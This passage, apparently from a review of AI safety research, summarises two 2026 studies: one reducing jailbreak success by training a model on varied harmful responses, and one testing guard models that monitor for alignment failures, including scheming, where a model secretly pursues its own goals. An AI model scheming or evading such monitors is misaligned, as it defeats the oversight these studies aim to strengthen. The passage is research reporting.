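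Variety among the responses to a prompt may also help. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model against its own harmful responses. Attacks succeeded 75% of the time before training, 36% after training on ordinary samples, and 24% after training on responses chosen to show a wider range of failures. Another method of producing varied responses did worse than ordinary sampling, at 41%. The harmful rate can't guide the choice of which responses to train on, because it doesn't measure how a prompt's harmful responses differ.

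The clearest evidence against relying on variety comes from guard models, which monitor another model's output for problems. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) added different kinds of failure to their training data and tested them on kinds they hadn't seen. More varied data consistently helped them detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, but it had no effect on detecting other kinds of failure or made it worse. The result may not carry over to target models, which have to avoid producing failures rather than recognise them. The kinds of failure in that test may also have less in common than jailbreak tactics do, in which case training on one would help less with another.
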